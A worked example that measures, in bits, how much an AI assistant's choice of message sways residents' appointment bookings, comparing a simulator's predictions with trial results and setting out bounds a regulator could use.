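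In a first trial with 1,000 residents per message, 50% book after the neutral description and 62% after the encouragement. If the assistant sends each message equally often, its choice carries 0.011 bit. An analyst then uses a simulated reader to search thousands of other drafts. The simulator predicts that 80% of residents will book after the best one, which would give 0.073 bit. In a retest with 2,000 new residents, split evenly between the two messages, 66% book after the new message and 50% after the neutral one, which gives 0.019 bit.

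The new message raised bookings by 16 points, about half of the predicted 30, and carried about a quarter of the predicted bits. The 95% confidence interval for the increase runs from 11.7 to 20.3 points. The evidence supports these figures:

| Figure | Bits | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound | 0.010 | Low end of the retest's interval |
| Best estimate for the retested pair | 0.019 | 66% against 50% |
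| High end for the retested pair | 0.031 | High end of the retest's interval |
| Unconfirmed scenario | 0.073 | The simulator's 80% against 50% |
| Upper bound if no message lowers bookings below 50% | 0.32 | 100% against 50% |
| Upper bound without that assumption | 1 | Two possible outcomes |

The simulator's 0.073 bit isn't an upper bound. People didn't respond as predicted to the message it ranked highest, and an untested message could do better than 80%. The 0.32 bit comes from imagining a message that gets everyone to book.

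The retest puts the assistant's capacity at 0.010 bit or more, so a regulator can conclude that the assistant can influence residents. The same evidence can't show that its capacity is below a limit of, say, 0.05 bit. The retested pair is below that limit, but the message set includes thousands of drafts that nobody has tried on people. It may also include messages that discourage booking. If one of those lowered bookings to 34%, the choice between it and the message that best encourages booking would carry 0.075 bit, about four times the best estimate.

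The regulator could ask for a trial of discouraging messages, or require the city to use only approved texts. If the neutral description and the new encouragement were the only approved texts, the interval from 0.010 to 0.031 bit would cover the assistant's whole capacity, and the city could show that this capacity was within the limit. The regulator's report should also give the model version, the date, the time span and what the assistant knows about residents, since the figures could change with any of them.

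If 10,000 residents receive the new message, about 6,600 should book (6,300 to 6,900). The simulator predicted 8,000, and the neutral description would produce 5,000. It isn't clear that the search was worthwhile. The new message did 4 percentage points better than the original encouragement, but the interval for that difference runs from −0.2 to 8.2 points, and the two results come from separate trials. A direct comparison with about 4,400 residents per message would narrow the margin to 2 points either way.

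The designer could also add the retest results to the simulator's data, search again and test the new winner on more people. Booking rates are a better guide than bits for choosing what to send, though, because sending everyone the best encouragement fills the most appointments but conveys no information.
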